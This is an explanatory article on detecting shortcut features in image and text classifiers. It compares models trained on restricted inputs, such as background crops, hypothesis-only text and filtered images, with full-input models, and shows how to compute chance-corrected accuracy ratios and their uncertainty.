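# Measuring shortcut reliance by comparing models trained on restricted features with models trained on full inputs

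## What shortcuts are and how the two-model comparison works

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but isn't what the task's designers wanted to test. For example, grass in the background of a photograph predicts "cow" well if nearly every cow in the dataset stands in a field. To estimate how much accuracy a suspected cue offers, researchers can train two models of the same design, one on the ordinary data and one on only the cue, and compare their scores. Versions of this test for photographs go back to at least 2008, and versions for text spread from 2018.

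### Classifiers, features and chance

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cow" or "horse", or an X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The correct class for an input is its label. Instead of a person writing the classification rule by hand, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples, called the training set.

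A feature is any property of the input that could bear on the label, such as the outline of a skin lesion or the presence of the word "not". In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) use a stricter definition for their mathematics, in which a feature takes exactly as many values as there are classes. Their example sorts red and green handwritten digits into two classes, "below five" and "five or above". A digit's colour and its group each take two values, so both are features under this definition.

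A classifier can also memorise its examples, so researchers hold back part of the data as a test set and report accuracy, the share of test examples the classifier gets right. They usually split the data at random, so both parts have the same statistical make-up. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, the score possible by guessing without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is right 10% of the time. If one class is more common than the others, always guessing that class scores higher than guessing at random.

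### Shortcuts and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many known failures under the term "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one example, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The state of the lungs is the core feature, meaning the information the task is meant to test, and the token is the shortcut feature.

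Skin cancer images are a similar case, where the core feature is the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, made versions of a dataset that hid the lesion. One showed only its silhouette and the surrounding skin, and another covered it with a box that also hid its border. Classifiers stayed accurate on these versions. *CAMEO* (2026), a later paper on skin diagnosis, attributes the remaining accuracy to rulers, ink markings, hair and the borders of the frame.

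In text, the cue can be a single word. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. All 52 uses of "Nobody" in the second sentences were in pairs labeled "contradiction". A classifier that learns this pattern can label those pairs correctly without using the first sentence.

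The field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues find three: a feature that works on familiar data but fails on different data, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state a version of the first in terms of information. They define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. The two-model comparison can use a looser definition, in which a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand, is not part of the intended solution, and may fail on other data. Somebody still has to decide what the intended solution is, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends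 on who is judging, though people often have firm expectations about it.

### Why a high test score does not expose a shortcut

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned where the shapes appeared instead of the shapes themselves.

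At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Scores on pictures with the old arrangement can't distinguish these rules. A random split causes the same problem in real datasets, because the cue then appears in the test set in the same proportion as in the training set. A larger dataset doesn't fix this, because the added photographs would still show cows in fields.

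A model that relies on an irrelevant feature can get the higher ordinary score. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers trained on data with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The first misclassifies two training points, while the second, which follows the irrelevant feature, gets every training point right. When the link between the irrelevant feature and the class reverses in the test data, the first makes no errors and the second gets every point wrong.

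One way to detect reliance on a shortcut is to collect test data in which the cue no longer correlates with the label, but such data can be expensive or impossible to get. The two-model comparison uses the existing dataset instead.

### The procedure

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the restricted-model half of the comparison in four steps, for data in which each example has several parts. The procedure below extends those steps to any cue and adds the model trained on full inputs.

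1. Choose the suspected cue, such as the background of a photograph.
2. Reduce every example in the training set and the test set to that cue, and leave the labels as they were.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set. This is the restricted model.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.
5. Train a model of the same architecture, by the same training procedure, on the untouched training set, and measure its accuracy on the untouched test set. This is the full model.
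6. Compare the two accuracies, usually by dividing the restricted model's by the full model's, with chance accuracy alongside.

The third step trains a new model because one trained only on whole photographs may make errors on a blank corner simply because the corner is unlike its training data. A new model can learn during training to use whatever information the corner contains. The fifth step keeps the architecture fixed because, if the full model also had an architecture that learned better, nobody could tell how much of its lead came from the extra information.

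### Blank backgrounds

The practice comes partly from face recognition. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets*, took six public collections of face photographs and cut from each picture a small rectangle that contained no face or hair. A classifier then had to identify the person from the rectangle alone.

| Collection | People | Chance accuracy | Accuracy from the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
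| Color FERET | 994 | about 0.1% | 13.5% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 4.5% | 73% |
| ORL | 40 | 2.5% | 79% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 10% | 94% |
| Essex | 100 | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 10% | 99% |

Some of these figures are less surprising because the ORL rectangles usually included a bit of clothing and the makers of the Essex collection deliberately gave each person a different background. The JAFFE result is striking because the rectangles showed only blank background, yet the classifier still named the right person 94% of the time. Shamir recommended that developers of face recognition methods run the same test and subtract the amount by which background accuracy exceeds chance from their accuracy on the faces.

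Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, applied the idea to nine collections of object photographs, using squares of 20 by 20 pixels. Classification accuracy was above chance on all nine, ranging from 7.6% on PASCAL, where chance was 5.3%, to 70.6% on COIL-100, where chance was 1%. Most of the squares came from the centre of the picture, so they could contain part of the object, and a 20-pixel patch of an object's surface is not obviously a shortcut. The NEC Animals collection allowed a cleaner test, in which squares from the bottom right corner, containing no part of the animal, gave 33.7% accuracy against 1.7% by chance.

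Their explanation is that photographers often take all the pictures of one object in a single session. Slight differences in the lighting or the camera sensor's temperature, which people would not notice, then mark the whole class. A further experiment supports the view that the squares carried marks of the collection rather than the object. A classifier trained to tell cars from animals on squares from the Caltech 101 collection scored 72.6% on other squares from that collection, but about 50%, which is chance for two classes, on squares from three other collections.

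These studies used hand-designed measurements of texture, edges and pixel statistics. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, repeated the test with convolutional neural networks, the standard design for images at the time, and again got high accuracy from parts of images with no relevant content. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, give some of the accuracy figures: 87.8% on background squares from a Yale face collection, where chance was about 3.6%, and 30.75% on squares from a set of endoscopy images, where chance was 12.5%.

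### Hypothesis-only models

The textual version developed in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about the truth of another. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. Assuming the premise is true, the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be either.

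Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed photo captions to about 2,500 paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to write three new sentences per caption, one for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels.

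Without the caption, nobody can say whether "There are animals outdoors" is true, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should get about a third of the labels right. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier on SNLI. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, their classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

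"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" traces the result to the habits of workers who had to write many sentences quickly. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that everyone in the picture was asleep. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. The example in the instructions probably encouraged these habits, since it contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence ends in a purpose. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% must come from many small habits combined.

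Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets at about the same time. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat the score from always guessing the most common label. It reached 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for any model, including those that also used the premise. Many of the hypotheses in that dataset were statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues rightly hesitate to group this knowledge with a telltale word like "Nobody". Knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language, so a high score from restricted inputs does not by itself show that the cue is a bad one.

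Neither group reported quite the comparison described above. Gururangan and colleagues' main classifier was a simple one based on counts of words and word pairs, much weaker than the neural networks of the day. Poliak and colleagues adapted an existing neural network, but compared its score with the score from always guessing the most common label and with other systems' published results. Feng and colleagues came closer with a classifier built on the language model BERT, which scored 88.28% on SNLI with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, a ratio of about 0.79.

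Researchers still use hypothesis-only models, and the cues these models detect can come from language models as well as from hurried human writers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports results for a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses. The classifier scored 72% on SNLI's test set and 88% on hypotheses written by the language model GPT-4, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain cues similar to those in the crowd workers' hypotheses, but stronger.

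### Sufficiency and reliance

All of these scores measure sufficiency, meaning how well a type of model can predict the label from the cue alone. Reliance is how much a particular trained model's predictions depend on the cue. A model that sees both sentences may or may not use the cues that a hypothesis-only model has to use. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence shows reliance or only sufficiency. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading models of 2018 relied heavily on such cues, whereas Srikanth and Rudinger stated the opposite view in the title of their 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

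## Making inputs that contain only the suspected shortcut

A restricted model's score depends on how the researcher made its inputs. If a corner of a photograph cropped to exclude a cow still includes its ear, the model may score well by recognising cows. A good restricted input keeps the suspected cue intact and removes all other information about the label, but few methods do both completely.

### Removing part of the input

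When examples have several parts, the simplest method is to remove one. A hypothesis-only model is trained without the premise, and a model that answers questions about pictures can be trained without the pictures. Researchers call a model trained this way a partial-input baseline. Removing one part leaves the rest intact but also removes any relation between them. Because the dataset already comes in parts, nobody has to decide where the cue begins and ends. The drawback is that a model can use the remaining part in several ways. A hypothesis-only score, for example, doesn't show how much the model relied on telltale words, sentence length or general knowledge.

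A photograph has no ready-made parts, so researchers mask a region of it instead. They paint over the object to keep only the background, as Bissoto and colleagues did with skin lesions, or do the reverse. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show how much the results depend on the shape of the mask. They took photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and labelled each one "male" or "female" based on its captions. They then trained a network to predict the label from differently masked versions, to find out which parts of the photographs are associated with it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 50%.

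| What the network saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Scene, with the person blacked out along their outline | 79.6% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Scene, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| White rectangle on black, where the person was | 58.0% |

Blacking out the person along their outline hides the face and the colour of the clothes but leaves a shape that can reveal hair length or a skirt. A rectangle hides the shape but also covers more of the scene, so the drop from 79.6% to 70.8% could come from losing either or both. The rectangle's size is still informative, because people labelled "female" filled 18% of the picture on average and people labelled "male" 13%. To test the scene alone, a researcher would have to hide the person's size as well.

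The colour of the mask matters too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers added artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured patch or a photographic background, to pictures of clothes. They isolated the background by filling the garment's place with the dataset's average background, so that no garment-shaped cut-out would reveal the answer. They isolated the patch by putting it on an otherwise uniform image of the same average colour. They showed these images to models they had already trained, but the same images could be used to train a restricted model.

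A masked image can still contain a lot of information. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test on four classes of brain tumour scans with the brain masked out. Classifiers still got 84.1–88.5% of the scans right, compared with 91.5–93.8% for full scans and 25% by chance. These classifiers were linear probes, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a large network whose weights stay fixed. Networks retrained from scratch on the masked scans might score differently.

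### Summarising and shuffling

A summary can discard much more than a mask does. The mean colour of an image, which is the average of its red, green and blue values over all pixels, keeps overall brightness and tint but no shapes, textures or positions. Meister and colleagues predicted their gender labels from these three numbers with an AUC of 58.0%. They think this works because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin.

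A less drastic way to summarise an image is to shrink it, which keeps a rough layout of the colours but destroys fine detail. When Meister and colleagues shrank their photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, the network scored about 61.9% on colour images and 51.9% on grey ones, so almost everything it could still use at that size was colour.

Shuffling an image's pixels keeps their colors but changes their positions. A shuffled photograph of a cow has as many green pixels as the original, but the cow, the blades of grass and the horizon are gone. Shuffling each image in its own random order removes all information about position. Some of that information survives if every image is shuffled in the same order, because the pixel from the top left corner always lands in the same place. A network could then learn that a certain scattered set of pixels is often sky blue.

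Researchers can also cut the image into square patches and shuffle them. This keeps whatever fits inside a patch, such as fur or an eye, but destroys the arrangement of the patches. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) proposes this method for datasets whose photographs have no blank background to crop.

### Filtering frequencies

Any greyscale image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up abrupt changes, such as fur, printed letters and the edge of a roof. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern, and its inverse turns the strengths back into a picture.

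To filter an image, a researcher applies the Fourier transform, sets some of the strengths to zero and converts the result back. A low-pass filter keeps the wide stripes, which leaves a blurred picture that still shows the large light and dark areas. A high-pass filter keeps the narrow stripes, which leaves only faint outlines and textures.

A single frequency band can contain both shortcuts and legitimate features. For example, the grain of a particular camera and the sharp border of a skin lesion are both high-frequency cues. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search for the frequencies that matter for each class instead of choosing a whole band in advance. They keep only about 5% of the frequencies in a photograph and check whether an already trained model still recognises the class. Such small sets of frequencies typically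 correspond to textures, shapes or colours. Their test uses the same kind of input as a two-model comparison, but they don't train a new model on the filtered images.

### Extracting edges, depth and objects

An edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply and leaves the rest blank. The result looks like a line drawing, with outlines but no colour or shading. A depth map replaces each pixel with an estimate of its distance from the camera, shown as a shade of grey. It keeps the scene's spatial layout but removes colour and surface texture.

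Two other methods keep the identity of objects. A segmentation map colours each pixel by the kind of thing it shows, such as wall, building or sky, so it keeps where each thing is but removes what it looks like. Object boxes keep only a rectangle around each detected object and the name of its class.

Simple arithmetic can find edges, but depth maps, segmentation maps and object boxes usually come from other neural networks. The restricted input then depends on what those networks learned, including their mistakes. If a segmentation network has never learned to recognise surgical rulers, its maps won't show them, and training a model on those maps can't reveal that rulers predict the label.

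### Keeping only some of the words

When the suspected shortcut in a text is a set of words, such as "no", "not" and "nobody", the researcher can remove all the other words. Deleting them keeps the listed words in order but loses the length of the text and the distances between words. Replacing each of them with the same placeholder keeps length and position as well, which can change the result. In SNLI, for example, the crowd workers' neutral sentences tended to be longer, so placeholders would let the restricted model use length as a second cue.

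Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. To test formatting alone, they kept only the formatting marks, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, and replaced all other text with "xxx". A classifier trained on these texts was right 73.1% of the time.

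The same study tested other text transformations. Shuffling the words of each answer, after removing punctuation and formatting, keeps the vocabulary but destroys grammar and word order. This lowered the score only to 88.9%. Shuffling the letters destroys the words too, and the score fell to 39.1%. When another language model summarised each answer in a paragraph, which keeps the gist but destroys most of the original wording, the classifier scored 58.1%. Cutting each answer down to its first token, which is a word or part of a word, gave a score of about 50%. According to the study, ChatGPT often began with "certainly", for instance.

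These scores suggest that word choice alone was enough for most of the accuracy. Formatting alone also scored far above chance, so the results don't show that the other cues were useless.

### Telling three image collections apart

The widest comparison of image transformations uses dataset classification, an artificial task in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros introduced the task in 2011 as the game "Name That Dataset", to show that image datasets had recognisable characteristics of their own.

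Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived the game with three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

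The network was evidently using something that people find hard to see. Liu and He suspected traces of image compression or colour processing, so they trained and tested networks on images they had blurred, recoloured, covered in noise or shrunk. Accuracy fell but stayed high, at 68.4% for images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They took this as evidence that such traces were not the main explanation, but could not identify what was.

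Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the answer by training ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with about 28 million adjustable numbers, on differently transformed images. For each transformation, they trained a new copy on 1 million images per collection for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) and tested it on 10,000 other images per collection. They repeated the sampling and training three times and averaged the results. Accuracy with untransformed images was 82.0%, slightly lower than Liu and He's figure because the training was only about a quarter as long.

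| Input | What it keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | Nothing | 33.3% |
| Mean colour | Overall brightness and tint | 48.5% |
| Pixels shuffled, new random order for each image | The set of colours | 52.2% |
| Pixels shuffled, same order for all images | The set of colours and some position | 58.5% |
| Object boxes | Names, sizes and places of objects | 61.9% |
| Segmentation map | Kind of thing at each pixel | 69.8% |
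| Low frequencies, in grey | Gradual changes in brightness | 70.4% |
| Edges | Lines where brightness changes sharply | 71.0% |
| Depth map | Distance from the camera | 73.1% |
| High frequencies, in grey | Fine texture and sharp outlines | 79.2% |
| Untransformed image | Everything | 82.0% |

Mean colour worked mainly because YFCC's images are darker than the others. The network identified YFCC images well but often confused CC with DataComp. A network trained on high frequencies without colour scored within three points of one trained on full images.

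Zeng and colleagues concluded that the collections differ substantially in what their images show and in the shapes and spatial layout of the objects. Consistent with this, their analysis of objects and captions found many outdoor scenes with people in YFCC, and many products on white backgrounds and digital graphics in DataComp. To check for hidden processing traces, they passed every image through a network that compresses and then rebuilds it, which may remove such traces. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%, so they judged that the traces mattered less than the content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue instead, in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, that the accuracy often comes more from traces of the images' original resolution than from their content.

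The accuracies in the table can't be added together, because different transformations can preserve the same information. The low-frequency and high-frequency images split each grey picture into two complementary pieces, yet either piece alone gave most of the accuracy, so much of the useful information must be present in both. Zeng and colleagues also tested pairs of transformations by giving the network both versions of each image. In this set of runs, object boxes scored 61.5% and shuffled pixels 52.2%, and together they reached 68.9%, so each added something. Object outlines scored 73.1% both alone and with the boxes added, so the boxes gave the network nothing useful that it couldn't already get from the outlines.

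As a further control, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the networks were merely memorising images. They drew three random samples from YFCC alone, reduced the images to boxes or edges, and trained networks to tell the samples apart. When the training set was small enough, the networks could memorise it perfectly, but they scored about 33% on new images, which is chance. A high score on new images therefore requires real differences between the collections.

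Dataset classification has no core feature, because nobody intended the label to depend on any particular property of the image. The experiment therefore measures how well each kind of information predicts the label on its own, but doesn't identify which kinds are shortcuts.

### How the transformation defines a simple cue

Researchers often describe shortcuts as simple cues, but what counts as simple depends on the transformation they choose. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled image patches, accuracy was 52.2% with patches of one pixel. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it came close to the 82.0% for untransformed images, whether the order was random or fixed. A researcher who tested only one of these sizes would conclude that simple cues explain either little of the accuracy or nearly all of it, depending on the size.

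The second conclusion would require a very broad sense of "simple". Zeng and colleagues' network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which divide into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch can hold a small face, a few printed letters or part of a wheel, and the network sees all 196 together. Shuffling the patches destroys the picture's composition but keeps most of its recognisable content. In a dataset of cows and horses, the patches would include pieces of hide, hooves and horns, which belong to the core feature. A high score would then show that the animals are recognisable from their parts, but would provide little evidence about grass.

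Segmentation maps may also contain more than the suspected shortcut, even though they look crude. Zeng and colleagues produced theirs with a large network trained to recognise 150 kinds of thing, and a map that marks an animal's pixels as "cow" already contains the answer. Mean colour is much simpler, since three numbers can't describe an animal.

Using a small model is also different from simplifying its input. Liu and He trained a network with only about 7,000 parameters on full images, and it still identified which of the three collections an image came from 72.4% of the time. This suggests that fairly simple rules work well, but because the network received full images, the result doesn't show which cue it used.

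Even for a simple cue, the score depends on the network. On images with shuffled pixels, ResNet-34, an older design, scored 60.8% and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 52.2%, although the two were within about five points on every other transformation. A network can therefore score at least 60.8% from colour alone, so ConvNeXt-Tiny's score underestimates how much a network can learn from it.

It is safest to name the suspected cue first, then choose the transformation that keeps it and as little else as possible. If the cue is the grass behind cows, a crop or mask can show the field without the animal. Shuffling image patches instead measures how much the label depends on the arrangement of the picture.

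### Keeping the original format and size

The two models being compared need the same architecture, so the restricted input must be in a format that architecture accepts. ConvNeXt-Tiny takes a grid of pixels with three colour values each, so it can't take an image's mean colour as just three numbers. Zeng and colleagues therefore filled the whole image with its mean colour, which kept the original size and format.

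Meister and colleagues instead gave the three numbers to a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier. Their 58.0% and the 93.4% for whole photographs therefore come from different models as well as different information. The change of model probably mattered little here. When they used the original network on photographs shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, which removes nearly everything except colour, they got 59.2%. Without that second test, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the weaker classifier.

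Zeng and colleagues had a model write a one-sentence caption for every image, then trained a text classifier to identify each image's collection from its caption. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time. This is only loosely comparable to ConvNeXt-Tiny's 82.0% on the full images, because a text model can't have the same architecture. They also used an image generator to turn the captions back into pictures, on which ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 58.1% accuracy. This made the input formats match, but the image generator could lose information from the captions.

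The same information can produce different scores in different formats. Zeng and colleagues got 69.8% when they drew their segmentation maps as ordinary colour pictures, and 67.6% when they supplied the maps as a stack of 150 black-and-white layers, one for each kind of thing. They suggest that the network handles the compact colour picture better than the mostly empty layers.

Changing the arrangement of the pixels can make the results hard to interpret, even if the restricted input is the same size as the original. Erukude and colleagues trained networks on pictures of the Fourier transform, without converting them back. Each picture had as many pixels as the original, but each pixel represented a wave pattern instead of a place in the scene. Accuracy fell from about 59% to 38% on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, and from about 100% to 80% on COIL-20, a set of objects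 photographed on a turntable. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels, and neighbours in a Fourier picture are not neighbours in the scene. Erukude and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could mean that useful cues were lost or only that the network worked poorly with the format. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by converting their filtered images back into ordinary pictures.

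A small crop, such as a blank corner of 20 by 20 pixels, must be enlarged or padded to match the network's input size. Enlarging it stretches its texture, while placing it on a plain canvas keeps the texture but leaves most of the input empty. Either choice is defensible if the researcher applies it to every image in every class.

The order of the steps matters as well. During training, researchers usually crop and resize images at random to add variety. Resizing an image after filtering it shifts the frequencies, and resizing it after shuffling its patches leaves the patches in different sizes. Zeng and colleagues therefore filtered and shuffled after the random cropping and resizing. They also switched off random changes of brightness and contrast for segmentation maps, because the colours in those maps stand for objects, and changing a colour could label one object as another.

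## Computing the ratio and correcting it for chance

Once both models are trained and tested, the researcher has two accuracies to compare. The accuracy ratio divides one by the other:

R = A_r / A_f

A_r is the restricted model's accuracy on the restricted test inputs, and A_f is the full model's accuracy on the untouched test inputs. If A_r is 0.60 and A_f is 0.80, the ratio A_r / A_f is 0.75.

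Part of each accuracy comes from guessing, however. With two equally common classes, a model that has learned nothing still scores 0.50, which gives a ratio of 0.625 against the same full model. The chance-corrected ratio subtracts c, the accuracy of the best guess without any input, from both numbers:

R_c = (A_r − c) / (A_f − c)

In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33.

Subtracting chance accuracy c makes sense for a model that can work out the answer to a share k of the examples from its input and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the restricted model's k by the full model's k cancels the (1 − c) and gives R_c. Real models don't split examples this cleanly, so R_c is only a rough guide to how many answers the cue provides.

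### Choosing the chance level

When the classes are equally common, c is one divided by the number of classes. Otherwise, it is the most common class's share of the test set.

One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested shows how much this matters. Add-One RTE asks whether a sentence still follows from another after somebody adds or removes an adjective. It has two classes, but 85.27% of its test examples belong to one of them. The hypothesis-only model simply gave every example that label, so it also scored 85.27%, while the best published model scored 92.2%. The raw ratio is 0.92. Setting c to 0.50 because there are two classes gives 0.84, which still looks like strong evidence of a shortcut. Setting c to 0.8527 gives 0, which is the right answer for a model that learned nothing useful from the hypotheses. (The two models had different architectures, so this example illustrates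 only the arithmetic.)

The most common class can have a different share in each part of a dataset, so c has to be computed on the same examples as the two accuracies. In Add-One RTE, for example, that class made up 75.10% of the development set.

The guess must also ignore all of the input. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) mentions that in a popular dataset of questions about pictures, the answer to "how many" questions is typically "2". A model has to read the question to exploit this, so if the restricted model sees only questions, the accuracy it gains this way belongs in A_r, not c.

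### An example where the correction reverses the ranking

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on restricted and full inputs from two datasets. On SNLI, the restricted model saw only the hypothesis.

The other dataset, δ-SNLI, adds a third sentence, the update, to SNLI pairs labelled "neutral". The model must decide whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant" neither confirms nor rules out the hypothesis "He is eating food", and the update "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely. The restricted model saw only the update.

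The first two columns of numbers below are their accuracies, and the ratios follow from them.

| Dataset | A_r | A_f | c | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| δ-SNLI | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The raw ratio is slightly higher for δ-SNLI, but the corrected ratio is much higher for SNLI. This is because a useless cue gives a raw ratio of c / A_f, not 0. This floor is 0.37 for SNLI and 0.61 for δ-SNLI, so a raw ratio of 0.79 is much closer to the floor on δ-SNLI than it would be on SNLI. The corrected ratio is the distance from the floor to the raw ratio, divided by the distance from the floor to 1.

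Small errors in c have little effect on the corrected ratio here. The most common class makes up 34.28% of SNLI's test set, and using that figure for c instead of one third changes the ratio from 0.64 to 0.63.

### Interpreting the result

A corrected ratio near 0 means the restricted model did hardly better than guessing. Either the cue carries little information about the label, or this type of model couldn't learn to use it. A ratio near 1 means the cue alone was enough to nearly match the full model. But a high ratio doesn't show that the full model uses the cue. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises to change the correct label, their full model usually predicted the new label.

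A ratio above 1 means that the restricted model scored higher than the full model. This can happen by luck, because the full model trained badly, or because the transformation made useful information easier to learn. A negative ratio usually means that the restricted model happened to score slightly below chance.

The corrected ratio becomes unstable when the full model barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose c is 0.50, the restricted model scores 0.53 and the full model scores 0.55. The corrected ratio is 0.60, but it would be 1.00 if the full model scored two points lower and 0.43 if it scored two points higher. On SNLI, lowering the full model's accuracy by two points only moves the ratio from 0.64 to 0.66. The ratio also means little when the full model has learned almost nothing, because there is hardly any above-chance performance for a cue to reproduce.

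### Published versions of the ratio

There is no standard name for either ratio, and published scores differ in both what they compare and what they divide by.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) defines a "mirage score" as a model's accuracy on questions about images when the images are missing, divided by its accuracy when they are present. This is the raw ratio, but it compares two tests of one trained model instead of two separately trained models. Four commercial models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

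These scores include correct answers that the models could get by guessing. On a benchmark with four answer options per question, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses randomly without them would have a mirage score of 31%. Asadi and colleagues stress that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added. This means the raw ratio was always above 0.5, which guessing alone would achieve on any balanced two-option test. The high scores are still informative, but scores corrected for chance would be easier to compare across benchmarks.

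Gat and colleagues measure how much accuracy a trained model loses when each question comes with a picture from a different example. They divide this loss by the model's original accuracy, which gives one minus a raw ratio, and separately by 1 − c, the largest possible improvement over guessing. Neither result equals one minus the corrected ratio, which would require dividing by A_f − c.

Poliak and colleagues leave out the full model and report the restricted model's gain over c as a percentage of c. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 34.72 points, or 101%. Because so many versions of the score are in use, researchers should publish A_r, A_f and c so that readers can calculate whichever one they need.

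### Uncertainty from the test set

Both accuracies would change somewhat with a different test set, and the standard error measures the typical size of this change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy A on n independent examples as √(A(1 − A)/n). The δ-SNLI test set has 1,837 examples, so the standard errors are about 0.011 for the restricted model and 0.009 for the full model.

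Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives the usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio. Applied to the corrected ratio, it is:

SE(R_c) ≈ |R_c| × √[ s_r²/(A_r − c)² + s_f²/(A_f − c)² − 2·cov/((A_r − c)(A_f − c)) ]

The two standard errors are s_r and s_f, and squaring SE(R_c) gives the approximate variance. Setting c to 0 gives the approximate standard error of the raw ratio. The covariance, cov, is the share of examples that both models get right, minus A_r × A_f, all divided by n. It is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same examples.

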